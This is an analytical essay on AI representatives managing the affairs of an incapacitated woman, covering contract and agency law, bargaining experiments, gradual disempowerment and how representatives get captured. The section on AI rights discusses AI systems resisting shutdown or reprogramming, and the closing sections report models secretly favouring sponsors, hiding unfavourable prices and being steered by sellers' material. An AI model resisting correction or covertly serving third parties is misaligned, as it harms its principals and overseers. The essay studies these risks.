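Suppose the woman, while still well, tells her software to spend no more than $3,000 on the boiler, and it orders one for $4,500. A human agent who did this would have exceeded their authority. The seller could enforce the contract only if the woman had given the seller reason to think the agent was authorized to spend that much, or if she approved the purchase afterwards. If the software is only a tool, it has no authority to exceed, so its order is her order, and a seller who didn't know about her limit can probably enforce it.

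UETA's special rule on mistakes protects people who make an error when dealing with someone else's automated system. A buyer who types 1,000 instead of 100 can cancel if the seller's system gave no chance to correct the error. The buyer must also report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. The rule does not apply when the buyer's own software makes the error, and the buyer then usually has to rely on the general law of mistake.

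UNCITRAL's guide starts from the principle that users bear the risk of what their systems do, even when it is unexpected. Article 8, which countries may leave out, makes an exception if the user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. If the woman's software sold her $30,000 car for $300, the buyer could not hold her to the sale. The exception would not protect her from a poor bargain, such as a sale at $27,000, because the buyer could reasonably take that for an ordinary price.

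Businesses can divide these risks differently by contract. In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard clauses that two companies could use.

### After the stroke

Neither UETA nor the UNCITRAL model law settles what happens when the user loses capacity. UETA doesn't change the general law of contract, and the UNCITRAL model law doesn't change the law of agency. Section 14 of UETA overcomes the objection that no human looked at the deal, but not the objection that the woman can no longer make a deal after her stroke.

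If the software is her tool, the contracts it makes are hers, and American law generally lets her, or someone acting for her, cancel those made while she lacked capacity. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* limits this right if the terms were fair, the other side did not know about the incapacity and cancelling would now be unjust. If the software is more like an agent, its authority ended when she lost capacity, since software cannot hold a durable power of attorney. One could argue instead that her intention when she set up the system is what counts. That argument is reasonable for a monthly payment she arranged herself, but much weaker for a contract the software makes three years later with a care company she had never heard of.

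In practice, many of her existing arrangements would continue. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, another American model statute, a bank may keep paying a customer's cheques until it knows that a court has found the customer incompetent. A plumber who repairs the burst pipe could probably keep a reasonable fee, because people who lack capacity must still pay a fair price for necessities. Anyone who bought the house through her software would take a far bigger risk, because a guardian could later ask a court to undo the sale.

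The safer arrangement is for her sister to hold a durable power of attorney and use the software herself. UNCITRAL's guide notes that the user of an automated system may be acting for somebody else, and the sister's authority would then make the contracts binding on the woman. But under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, the holder of a power may delegate her authority only if the document expressly allows it. Letting a program decide whether to sell the house, unlike letting it pay the gas bill, looks very much like delegation, even if the law calls the program a tool. A careful lawyer would therefore specify in the document which decisions the sister may leave to software.

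### Project Deal

A contract can be valid and still be a bad bargain. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how well AI agents bargain when nobody approves their decisions. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each employee then got an agent with those instructions and $100 to spend. The agents advertised goods, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting the employees again.

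Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Employees learned which market was real only after answering a survey, and they then exchanged the goods.

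In the two mixed markets, employees with Opus completed 2.07 more deals on average than those with Haiku. Anthropic also compared 44 items that sold in both markets, once through each model, and found that Opus got $3.64 more per item, a large difference given the median price of $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

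Employees barely noticed the gap. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. They had seen the results of all four markets, a comparison that an ordinary customer never gets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual test. The survey therefore can't show whether a larger group would have noticed a difference.

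The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading cheap belongings with colleagues, and nobody had designed an agent to exploit the others. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey, and most of the deals they rated never took place. Both models came from the same company and are now several versions old. The experiment measured prices and satisfaction, which are imperfect guides to whether an employee was better off.

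### Larger stakes and weaker agents

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studied a simulated wholesale deal. A supplier can make a product for $30 a unit, and a retailer can sell it for $60. They have to agree on a quantity and a total payment, but only the retailer knows whether demand is high or low. When GPT-5.2 was the supplier and the weaker GPT-5-mini was the retailer, the supplier earned $931 on average. When the models swapped roles, the supplier earned $680, or 27% less. GPT-5.2 did better partly because it held out longer before agreeing. The $251 gap reflects both a weaker supplier and a stronger retailer, because the swap changed the model on both sides.

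These profits come from a game whose rules the models knew in full, so they measure how two models divide a gain and don't estimate what a household would lose. Other results are more useful for choosing a representative. When models bargained with copies of themselves, GPT-4o-mini reached a deal that lost money for one side in 36% of negotiations, although its instructions forbade this, while the strongest models never did. But a generally strong model could still bargain poorly. Qwen3-Max, the top Alibaba model that Liang and Xu tested, kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to the top models from OpenAI and Google. The cost of delay written into each agent's instructions affected the split more than the choice of model did, so an agent told that the care home must be paid by Friday may well settle for less.

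*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, June 2025) is a benchmark closer to ordinary shopping. AI agents haggled over electronics, vehicles and property, starting from real retail prices. In the baseline, both agents used DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time. When the buyer instead used GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen model, it paid between 1.1% and 2.1% more. When the seller used one of these weaker models, it accepted between 6.9% and 14.1% less, or about 9.5% less on average.

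The sellers' losses reported by Zhu and colleagues are differences in price, although the paper describes them as lost earnings. A shop whose costs are 80% of its normal price loses almost half its profit when it sells for 9.5% less. The percentages also come from only the 39 cases that every pair completed, where the average price was more than $1.4 million, so they mostly reflect expensive property. Two other findings matter for a representative with access to someone's savings. The smaller Qwen model exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Buyers of every kind also tended to bargain less hard when they had more to spend, so the woman might get better prices if the agent bargaining for her cannot see her bank balance.

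Studies disagree about whether better models bargain better. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) concludes that they do not. In its test, the seller of a house would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Human pairs typically settled at $230,000. Pairs of GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-4o-mini agents typically settled at $225,000, so the seller got nothing above the minimum. The test covered only four small OpenAI models, each paired with itself, so it is weak evidence about what a stronger model gains against a weaker one. It is better evidence that an agent can stay within its price limits and still get a poor price for a house.

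### Two dollars at a time

None of these studies followed a real person's affairs for years, so the effect on someone who cannot act has to be estimated. Suppose that the woman's representative makes 400 purchases a year at an average fair price of $100, which comes to $40,000. Suppose also that it pays 2% too much every time, roughly what the weakest buyers overpaid in the benchmark. The spending figures are invented, and the fixed rate is a simplification, since many household prices are not negotiable and the developer would probably replace the model within ten years. On these assumptions,

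loss = overpayment rate × yearly spending × years = 0.02 × $40,000 × 10 = $8,000

If she could have earned 4% a year on the money, the loss is about $9,600.

Each purchase costs her only $2 extra, and quotes from two honest plumbers differ by more than that. Suppose fair prices for the same job typically vary by $15 either way. Statisticians can work out how many purchases an auditor would have to compare with a fair price to detect the overpayment:

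n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / d)²

σ is the typical variation in price and d is the average overpayment. The two constants give the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real overpayment and a 5% risk of a false alarm. If σ is $15 and d is $2, the auditor needs to check n = 441 purchases, which is more than a year's worth. An auditor who checked 50 would miss the overpayment about five times in six.

Even the patient auditor would need to know the fair price of each job, which nobody records. The woman cannot complain, and her sister sees only plausible bills and accounts that balance. No one has stolen anything or taken a secret commission, so there is no disloyalty to find. At most, the sister may have been careless in choosing a weak agent, though she would have had no reason to think it was weak.

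She could create the missing comparison herself by having a second, stronger agent get a price for a random sample of purchases before the first agent commits. This is roughly how Anthropic found the price gap on the folding bike. It would take some time and money, but far less than checking every bill. The same small loss would matter more if it fell on everyone who could afford only a weak agent.

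### Bargaining and stewardship

One participant in Project Deal ended up with a snowboard identical to one they already owned. The agent had closed a deal that matched the participant's tastes very well, but it failed as a steward, because a steward would first have checked what the participant owned.

Stewardship means deciding what to buy, keep, sell or give away over many years, with the person's whole situation in view, whereas bargaining means getting good terms once somebody has decided to buy or sell. The experiments above provide almost no evidence about stewardship. A steward who pays the bills must notice that an insurance policy is about to lapse and that the woman no longer needs the gym membership she is still paying for. Investing her savings requires judging how long she may need care and how large a loss she could survive. Deciding whether to sell her home usually matters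 more than getting another $5,000 for it. Stewardship also covers gifts, which involve no bargaining. If she has always sent her niece $500 at Christmas, software designed to maximise her wealth would stop the payments, although she would probably want them to continue.

The law already treats these acts differently. The table gives the default rules in two American model statutes, the Uniform Power of Attorney Act and the 2017 act on guardianship and conservatorship. State laws vary.

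| Act | Holder of a durable power | Court-appointed conservator | Can a mistake be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying regular bills | General authority is enough | Usually needs no separate court order | Usually, through a refund |
| Buying and selling shares | General authority is enough | Usually needs no separate court order | Partly, but the price may have moved |
| Selling the home | General authority over land and buildings is enough | Needs a court order | Rarely |
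| Making a gift | Needs express authority, and the amount is normally capped | Needs a court order unless the gift is trivial | Rarely |
| Changing who receives a life insurance payment | Needs express authority | Needs a court order | Usually only while the person is alive |

Gifts and changes of beneficiary need express authority because they take wealth away from the principal or her chosen heirs, and the person making them may be tempted to favor a friend. A sale at a fair price leaves her with the money. A conservator faces a stricter rule when selling a home. This makes sense because a court chose the conservator, while the principal chose the holder of her durable power and could have withheld authority over the house.

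### Routine and irreversible acts

Electronic contract law does not make this distinction. NCCUSL considered excluding property sales from UETA but found no good reason to, so the Act lets software form a contract for a house as well as for a boiler. The Act keeps the requirement that a notary establish the signer's identity, and public registries normally require a notarised deed. A person therefore has to appear before a notary before the house is transferred, but the software may already have agreed to the sale by then.

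An irreversible act needs a different rule because it can be worth waiting for more information. Suppose the woman's doctors will know in three months whether she can go home, and keeping the house empty until then costs $6,000. If she recovers and the house has been sold, replacing it will cost her $60,000 more than keeping it would have. Assume other buyers would pay about the same later. With a 20% chance of recovery, selling now has an expected cost of 0.2 × $60,000, or $12,000, so her representative should wait. With a 5% chance, the expected cost is only $3,000, so selling now is cheaper. The break-even point is 10%. A system that only compared the offer with the market price would ignore both her chance of recovery and the cost of waiting.

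Asking permission for every routine act would defeat the purpose of having a representative. It makes more sense to cap spending, let the software act and check samples afterwards. The cap should apply to the total as well as to each payment, or the software could make a forbidden gift of $10,000 as 200 payments of $50. Checking a home sale or a large gift afterwards would be too late, so someone with legal authority should approve it beforehand, with an independent valuation and enough time for relatives to object.

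Doing nothing can also be irreversible. If the software waits for approval while the pipe floods the house or the insurance lapses, the woman may lose more than she would from a hasty contract. It should therefore have a narrow power to stop damage and keep existing insurance in place, and should report to her sister as soon as it uses that power. The buyer's offer is not an emergency, even though it expires in ten days. If the woman signed no durable power of attorney, a court may not appoint anyone in time, and the buyer may go elsewhere. That is usually a smaller loss than an unauthorised sale, because the house can still be sold later.

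## Whether personal AI representatives would preserve human power in an AI-run economy

Even if her AI representative pays every bill on time, the woman in the coma still needs a bank to release her money, courts to enforce her contracts, and police to keep strangers out of her house. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions could lose their reasons for doing such things for anyone. Gradual disempowerment is their term for the loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, government and culture, without any sudden takeover.

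### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues think that economies and governments serve people fairly well today because people steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on people. A company needs workers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

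Ordinary competition could remove human power. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* gives the example of a hammer manufacturer whose owner has known the workers' families for years. A competitor brings in robots and sells cheaper hammers, so the owner must do the same or close. As more firms automate, people earn less, spend less and pay less tax. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and runs its army with machines has less reason to educate its citizens or fear a strike. Kulveit told CBS News that such governments might resemble oil states, which tend to be authoritarian because they can do without most citizens' taxes. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, so the institutions a country has when the money arrives may matter a good deal.

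Losses of human influence in one area would worsen losses in others, because companies with money influence laws, and laws affect who makes money next. The decline might be hard to notice at first, because people could grow richer while their share of wealth and influence shrank. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer meet their basic needs.

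*Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique of this scenario and a similar one, disputes the assumption that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. The assumption is open to doubt because AI companies need chip factories, power stations and paying customers, and mass unemployment could disrupt all three. But a disruption might only delay the process, and would not by itself restore people's influence.

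Kulveit and colleagues recommend AI delegates that would advocate faithfully for people and keep up with the competition that is displacing them. Their paper lists the delegates as one of several measures and does not present them as a solution.

### A representative for everyone

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt would rely on them much more. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse"*, a post from May 2025, Greenblatt suggests that the problem would be mostly resolved if everyone had an aligned representative, meaning one that reliably pursues that person's interests. The post took about an hour and a half to write and calls its proposals quick guesses. It ranks representatives just below a rule that would let outsiders retrain companies' models. The case for them has four premises:

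- People now hold property and votes, so they have power to defend.
- Aligned representatives would let them use that power as well as anyone else.
- Representatives would warn them before they lost control, for example when a company was slipping away from its shareholders or a democracy from its voters.
- People could have these representatives before they had lost much power.

People would not need jobs for personal AI representatives to preserve their power. Someone who owns a millionth of the world's wealth and invests it as skilfully as the largest funds should keep roughly that share, whatever happens to wages. Greenblatt calls this "strategy stealing", because the small investor copies whatever works for the large ones.

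If all four premises are true, people keep about as much power as they have now, so the many people who own almost nothing still have little power.

### Nothing to bargain with

A commenter on Greenblatt's post asks what a representative could do for a low-paid worker replaced by robots. The worker has no savings and no skill that anyone will pay for, and good advice doesn't change that. The commenter asks sarcastically whether the representatives would organise marches on data centres.

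The worker still has a vote, however, and his labour has value until robots can do his job. Greenblatt wants people to negotiate while they have this power. A representative could help the worker campaign for a share in the automated firms, or explain which candidate's tax plan would leave him with an income. Once his labour is worthless, he depends on the state continuing to count his vote and act on it. The objection is therefore very strong against representatives that arrive after that point and much weaker against earlier ones.

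The same commenter asks who would pay for the system and protect it. Somebody would have to train loyal models and cover the computing costs of people with no income. A government that paid might insist that every representative obey the law first, and it could then change what representatives must do by rewriting the law. Another commenter replies that powerful parties, agencies and companies want different things, so some of them would defend the system against others.

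Rivalry protects people when the rivals compete for their votes or their business, but less so when the rivals share an interest in weakening them. Two companies that fight over every government contract could still both lobby against free representatives for their customers. For now, the suppliers are mostly large technology firms, and von Thun (2026), in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, notes that Google, Meta and Microsoft bundle agents with services people already use. Bundling solves the problem of paying for the agents, but it makes people depend on the companies they may need protection from.

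### Stronger representatives on the other side

Kulveit replied to Greenblatt in June 2025 with the post *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*. Kulveit accepts that representatives would help somewhat, but gives an example with made-up numbers in which people now have 60% of the world's capacity to pursue goals, while corporations and states have 20% each. Kulveit argues that if every person gets an AI representative, corporations and states will get them too, and they can afford better ones.

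Kulveit expects a cheap personal model to lose to the best model a company can run. Someone who sues a large company already faces more expensive lawyers, but those lawyers are human, so a clever opponent sometimes wins. Companies might also gain more from AI than individuals do, because they now lose time and information whenever work passes from one employee to another, and software could remove much of that loss. A company's AI systems can also share one plan, whereas millions of personal representatives must first find out what their principals agree on.

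A commenter on Kulveit's post asks why companies would end up harming their own shareholders. A corporation's AI threatens its owners only if they have lost control of the corporation, and alert representatives might prevent that. However, shareholders would benefit in proportion to their shares, and people without shares would not benefit at all.

Another commenter thinks personal representatives that share some values could coordinate much better than people do. A million tenants cannot meet to negotiate with their landlords, but their representatives might agree on terms within minutes. If so, AI would reduce a disadvantage that individuals have always had against organisations.

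A third proposal would have the government give every citizen an equally powerful representative and ban stronger private ones. The representatives would debate under fixed rules, as in the legislature of proxies that Schneier and Sanders imagine. This answers the objection about unequal strength, but it depends on the government treating citizens fairly. Kulveit similarly concludes that people need a state whose purpose is to empower them.

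Wealth could also make representatives unequal. Richer people could buy faster models and run more copies, and large fortunes may earn higher returns than small ones because some investments are open only to big investors. Strategy stealing would then fail even if no corporation or state took part.

Companies can also refuse to deal with a representative. The Journal's *Could an AI agent work for you*, an opinion piece from October 2026, reports that JPMorgan intends to block outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts. Citi and Bank of America have followed, and Amazon has blocked Meta's agent, Muse. Banks have a legitimate reason to worry about software that holds their customers' passwords. But a representative that can't access a customer's account can't move the savings to a better one, however capable it is. The AI AGENT Act would require the largest platforms to admit such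 agents.

Where companies do accept agents, the benefit may not last. The Business Times' *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies* describes how agents save people money they would otherwise lose through inattention, for instance by cancelling forgotten subscriptions or refinancing a mortgage. Companies could respond by raising prices for everyone, charging agents more than human customers, or giving agents slower service.

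### What a warning can do

A representative could read every company filing and every bill, so it might well notice when shareholders or voters were losing control. But there may be no single event to notice. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux of the research organisation RAND describes three ways in which people could lose the ability to decide. Software may take over a decision entirely. AI systems may join the group that decides. Or people may go on choosing, but only among options that an AI has selected, without learning what it left out. A personal representative narrows its owner's choices in this way whenever it shows them three insurance policies out of sixty.

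The warning would then have to come from the system causing the problem. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains power as its user stops questioning it. A developer who checks before release that no single answer can do much harm will miss this, because the system's influence grows with use. Boudreaux proposes tracking how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide. An outside auditor could collect those figures from thousands of users instead of relying on each representative to report its own influence.

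Knowing about the danger may also not be enough to avoid it. The owner of the hammer factory understands what robots will do to the town and buys them anyway. *The Silent Consensus*, a 2026 lecture by Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was speaking personally, argues more generally that each decision to delegate can make sense for the company that makes it, yet together these decisions could end human control of the economy even if every AI system is aligned. Ball denies that this is inevitable, but concedes that a plausible alternative is difficult to describe.

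The pressure could start well before companies operate without people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI in practice, suggests that people may first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are faster, even though their work reflects human values less well, a growing share of important work will drift away from what people want.

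Representatives might help preserve human power by making conditional promises. A hammer manufacturer's representative could offer to keep half the company's staff if competitors with 80% of the market did the same, and software could negotiate and monitor such a deal far more cheaply than people could. However, competition law might forbid the agreement, or a foreign competitor could refuse to sign it, in which case the owners would need a government to intervene.

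### Whether there is time

Greenblatt admits that good representatives may not arrive before much of the disempowerment has happened. There has been some progress since that post. In November 2026, *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) described AI agents as a mass-market consumer product, and most people still have jobs and votes. But these agents owe their users no clear duty of loyalty, so people have the software before the alignment that Greenblatt's argument needs.

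The commenter who asked about the redundant worker thinks AI representatives will never come at the right time to help. While AI is weak, the results depend on the user's skill, and a corporate legal department will use it better than a tired worker. By the time AI is good enough for skill not to matter, it can also replace the worker. This argument assumes that both changes happen together. A system may be able to explain a tax bill and vote someone's shares competently years before robots can do most physical jobs. In that case, the worker would for a time have both a good representative and some bargaining power. Nobody knows how long this period would last, and companies could shorten it by keeping their best models to themselves. Greenblatt therefore also wants them to release new models more often.

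### Owning capital without working

If people kept their property but no longer worked or governed, they would live on rents and dividends, much as landed aristocrats once did. That precedent is discouraging. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of Europe's capital and dominated its politics. Within about two centuries, they were a minor force in most industrial countries, often without a political revolution.

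One explanation is that the most valuable kind of capital changed from farmland to factories and railways, and many landowners invested in the new industries too little or too late. People who invest in index funds today could have the same problem, because these funds mostly hold established companies and much of the growth may go to new ones. Investors also cannot tell exactly how much a new kind of business will earn, so they accept too low a return, and whoever understands the business keeps the difference. Shareholders usually know far less about a company than its managers do, and they would know even less about one run by AI systems.

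Even a small leak adds up. If newcomers capture 1% of existing owners' share in each round of growth, the owners' share halves after about 69 rounds. If they capture half of it, less than a thousandth is left after ten. The owners need not become poor. When their capital grows at a rate r and all capital grows at a faster rate g, the fraction of their original share that remains after t years is

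((1 + r) / (1 + g))ᵗ

If r is 8% and g is 10%, after 50 years the owners are 47 times richer, but their share has fallen to 40% of what it was. They could buy far more of anything that machines can make in unlimited quantities, but they would be worse placed to bid for land or outspend somebody else's political campaign.

The comparison with aristocrats is weak because the engineers and industrialists of the time were working for themselves. If they had all served the landowners faithfully, the landowners might have kept their position. An aligned AI workforce would be faithful in this way, so the argument from history is weakest if Greenblatt's assumption about alignment is correct. Under current law, software also cannot own anything, so whatever existing owners lose goes to other people, such as the founders of AI companies. That would concentrate power among fewer people, but would not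 transfer it to AIs.

### Property rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose changing that law. They consider AI systems that match human abilities and have goals their makers did not intend. A company that owns such a system will want to shut it down or reprogram it, and the system has a reason to resist because either would stop it from pursuing its goals. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked.

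Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects to be switched off and has nothing more to lose. Promising not to switch it off also fails, because people cannot guarantee they will keep the promise as AI becomes more capable. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations do. People could then trade with AI systems, for example by supplying computing power in return for a cure for a cancer.

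A simplified formula shows why trade could keep the peace. Let v be what one side gains from a year of trade, δ the value of next year's trade relative to this year's, and W what it would gain by attacking now. If it expects the other side to stay peaceful, peace is the better choice when

v / (1 − δ) > W

With invented values of 10 for v, 0.9 for δ and 60 for W, peace is worth 100 and an attack is worth 60. If v falls to 5, peace is worth only 50, so the attack is worth more.

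The argument therefore depends on people continuing to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that people may keep a comparative advantage even if AI does every job better. An AI that earns $1,000 an hour designing drugs loses money by spending an hour in the garden if it can hire a person to do the work for $20. The economics is sound, but it doesn't guarantee the wage will cover the gardener's food. A woman in a coma has no labour to sell, although her representative could rent out her house.

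AI systems with property would have a reason to want courts that protect it, and they could lose it if they broke the law. *Against Coercion* (2026) adds that secure rights would protect AI systems from one another, so even a very powerful one would gain from keeping the arrangement. Both arguments explain why AI systems would want property law, but not fully why that law would continue to cover people. Human societies have often protected property within one group while taking it from another.

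Letting AI systems keep what they earned would also conflict with the worry about ownership, because wealth could then pass from human owners to software as well as to other people. Salib and Goldstein consider the related danger that AI systems would use contracts to gain power, and conclude that the incentives for peace outweigh it. They may be right about violence, but Kulveit and colleagues fear a peaceful loss of human influence.

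Some critics worry that rights for AI would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights often conflict, and that the law could balance an AI's rights against people's safety through due process. *Against Coercion* would go further and make an AI's ownership of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and computing resources inalienable.

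An AI fiduciary that owned property could compensate a principal for a loss, which Solum's trustee program could not do. But it would have interests that might conflict with the principal's, and a court might hesitate to replace it. For someone who cannot act for themselves, software that owns nothing seems safer, provided that the company behind it can pay for losses.

### Who would control redistributed capital

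People who own nothing now would need someone to give them income or capital. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) arranges the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over the capital itself. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here includes robots that can do physical work.

| Proposal | What citizens receive | Their control over the capital |
|---|---|---|
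| Philanthropy | Whatever the owners choose to give | None |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash payments | Only through votes for a government that taxes and regulates companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from a fund the state owns | Through the state, which is also a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Their own votes as shareholders |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Equipment they own, with a device to stop it | They can shut the equipment down themselves |

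A kill switch would work a little like a strike, in that people who no longer had labour to withdraw could withdraw machines instead. Trammell and Ho include it mainly to show how far control could go, and acknowledge that such devices could be very dangerous. The order in the table is not strict, since a democratic state that used its fund's votes aggressively might give citizens more control than millions of scattered shareholders would have.

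Kulveit and colleagues object that redistribution moves the problem to the state, because citizens would depend for their income on a government that no longer needed them. This objection is strongest against basic income, which a government can cut with a single vote. Trammell and Ho think such fears may be too fatalistic, since every developed country already supports large numbers of elderly and disabled people whose labour it does not need. The woman in the coma is evidence for their view, as the law protects her property although she contributes nothing. But the people who pay for that protection mostly work, vote and expect to grow old themselves. No country has yet tested whether the protection would survive if hardly anyone's labour was needed.

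AI representatives would make some of these proposals more attractive than others. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a state might give people capital instead of cash to invest themselves. People may save too little or invest badly, concentrated ownership may harm everyone else, and the state can do some things more cheaply at scale. A loyal representative could invest well and vote its owner's shares. That would weaken the argument about bad investments and make individual shareholdings more practical, but it would do little about concentrated ownership.

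A wealth fund has an advantage for people who cannot act, because it needs no decisions from them. Shares could also suit them, particularly if the law stopped a representative from selling every share. A kill switch would be the worst choice, because a hacker who took over an incapacitated person's representative could shut down a power station.

Ownership would probably keep people comfortable for a good while after they stopped working. It would preserve their influence only if they could still control the companies they owned and the government that enforced their property rights. That control would depend on how well their AI representatives performed against much stronger ones.

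### How much a stronger agent wins

Greenblatt and Kulveit disagree most about how much a person loses as the other side's agent becomes stronger relative to hers. If she loses only a few per cent however strong the other agent becomes, cheap representatives would preserve most of her power, but if her losses keep growing until she has almost nothing left, representatives would only slow the decline.

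Kulveit concedes that it is unclear whether personal AI representatives would preserve human power, and that no theory yet predicts the answer. The ACS research group, which he co-founded, began experiments in which AI systems bargained with one another, but cut them back almost entirely for lack of money. Experiments by Zhu and colleagues and by Liang and Xu compared a few existing models bargaining over simple deals, so they cannot show what happens when one side is far more capable.

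The answer may differ between markets and conflicts. Suppose the woman's representative is buying her home insurance and gets quotes from five companies. However capable its AI is, the most expensive insurer cannot charge much more than the next company for the same cover, because her representative can compare the policies and choose another. Her losses should therefore level off, though they might not if the insurers' agents colluded or hid exclusions in terms too complicated for her representative to understand.

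If the insurer refuses to pay a claim, she can't walk away. She has to face that company in court, where it can spend far more on its case than she can. The same is true when companies lobby for a law she opposes. In both cases, a small advantage in skill could decide the whole outcome, and the winner may get to write the rules for the next dispute. Kulveit's pessimism is therefore more convincing for courts and politics than for shopping.

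Researchers could test this by giving a citizen the same agent while making the opposing agent steadily stronger, first by improving its model and then by running more copies of it. They would measure the citizen's losses when she can choose between sellers, when she is in a lawsuit against one company, and when both sides are lobbying a legislature. They would then repeat each test with a thousand citizens whose weak agents can share information and act together. If citizens did much better in the group tests, Kulveit's argument about coordination would be much weaker, and inexpensive representatives would be far more useful than tests of single agents suggest.

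## How a representative can be captured, and who can stop it

The more capable a representative is, the more harm it could do the woman in the coma if it worked for somebody else. A representative is captured when it systematically serves someone other than its principal while appearing to serve the principal. Many bad outcomes are not capture because they lack the pattern, the beneficiary or the false appearance. The table shows the difference between capture and other bad outcomes for an AI system that hires plumbers for her.

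| Problem | Her bills | Who gains | What her sister believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Some too high, some too low | Nobody in particular | The software makes occasional mistakes |
| Incompetence | Most of them slightly too high | Whichever plumber gets the job | The software bargains well enough |
| Open conflict of interest | Perhaps too high from one chain | The chain and the software's maker | The chain pays the maker a commission, as the maker has told her |
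| Capture | Too high from one chain | The chain and the software's maker | The software picks the best plumber |

An auditor can distinguish capture from incompetence by changing only who stands to gain. Suppose two plumbers are equally good, and the auditor has plumber A pay the commission in half the trials and plumber B in the other half. If the software picks A 80% of the time when A pays and 30% when B pays, switching who pays has changed how often it picks A by 50 percentage points. A system that was only incompetent would pick A equally often in both halves. The auditor needs control over the commission to run this test, and the maker may refuse to give it unless a law requires it.

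A company can cause capture unintentionally by training a model on the wrong measure of success. A swindler who fools the software once has caused a breach of duty but hasn't captured it. The software is captured if the same trick works whenever somebody tries it, because anyone who knows the trick can then make the software serve them.

### The maker's commercial interest

A maker can favour its partners through training or through instructions the user never sees. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), cited earlier, found that most models favour sponsors. In its tests, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as its equivalent 83% of the time. GPT-5.1 interrupted a purchase with sponsored alternatives 94% of the time, and Qwen 3 Next hid unfavourable prices in 24% of comparisons. The models' behaviour also varied with the user's inferred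 wealth.

Better models will not remove the temptation to favor advertisers. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) points out that a model that better understands its user's needs can also match them to advertisements better, which makes each advertisement worth more. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes that brands bid for influence inside the model itself. The platform would adjust some of the model's artificial neurons, the small units that do its calculations, and the more it adjusted, the more prominent the winning brand would be in the answers. The design charges more for adjustments that spoil the answers, or discourages them. An auditor could not detect this influence by reading the model's instructions, because it comes from changes to the neurons.

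OpenAI now sells advertisements in ChatGPT. AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* reports that one of the company's published principles is that advertisements do not influence the answers. If OpenAI keeps that promise, it has an open conflict of interest, but this does not amount to capture. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* doubts that such promises last, citing what became of Facebook's on privacy, and expects the test to come when OpenAI's $2.5 billion advertising target gets harder to reach. A representative that acts alone is a harder case than a chatbot. Nobody is looking at its screen, so the only thing its maker could sell to advertisers is the decision itself.

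*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a user's request of about thirty tokens, or some twenty words, removed the bias towards sponsors in all twelve models it tested, except where the sponsored product was harmful. The woman's sister could add such a request to the software's standing instructions. The maker could still override it by ranking its own instructions higher or by altering the model. It would be safer for the woman's estate to pay the maker a flat fee, under a contract that forbids it to earn anything else from her affairs and lets an auditor run the test with the two plumbers.

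### Sellers who write for the machine

A representative reads pages and messages written by strangers, some of whom now write with it in mind. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) tested whether an outside company that knew nothing about a user could get a well-behaved agent to serve the company's interests. The company's material contained no false facts about the products and gave the agent no new permissions. With GPT-5 as the agent, simulated users approved the company's preferred option more often than when the material was neutral, by an average of 77, 47 and 34 percentage points in three test environments.

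Those users were language models, and real people may be harder to steer. The result is still worrying because asking the principal for approval is the usual safeguard, and here it failed. If the software asked the woman's sister instead, it might pass the seller's influence on to her.

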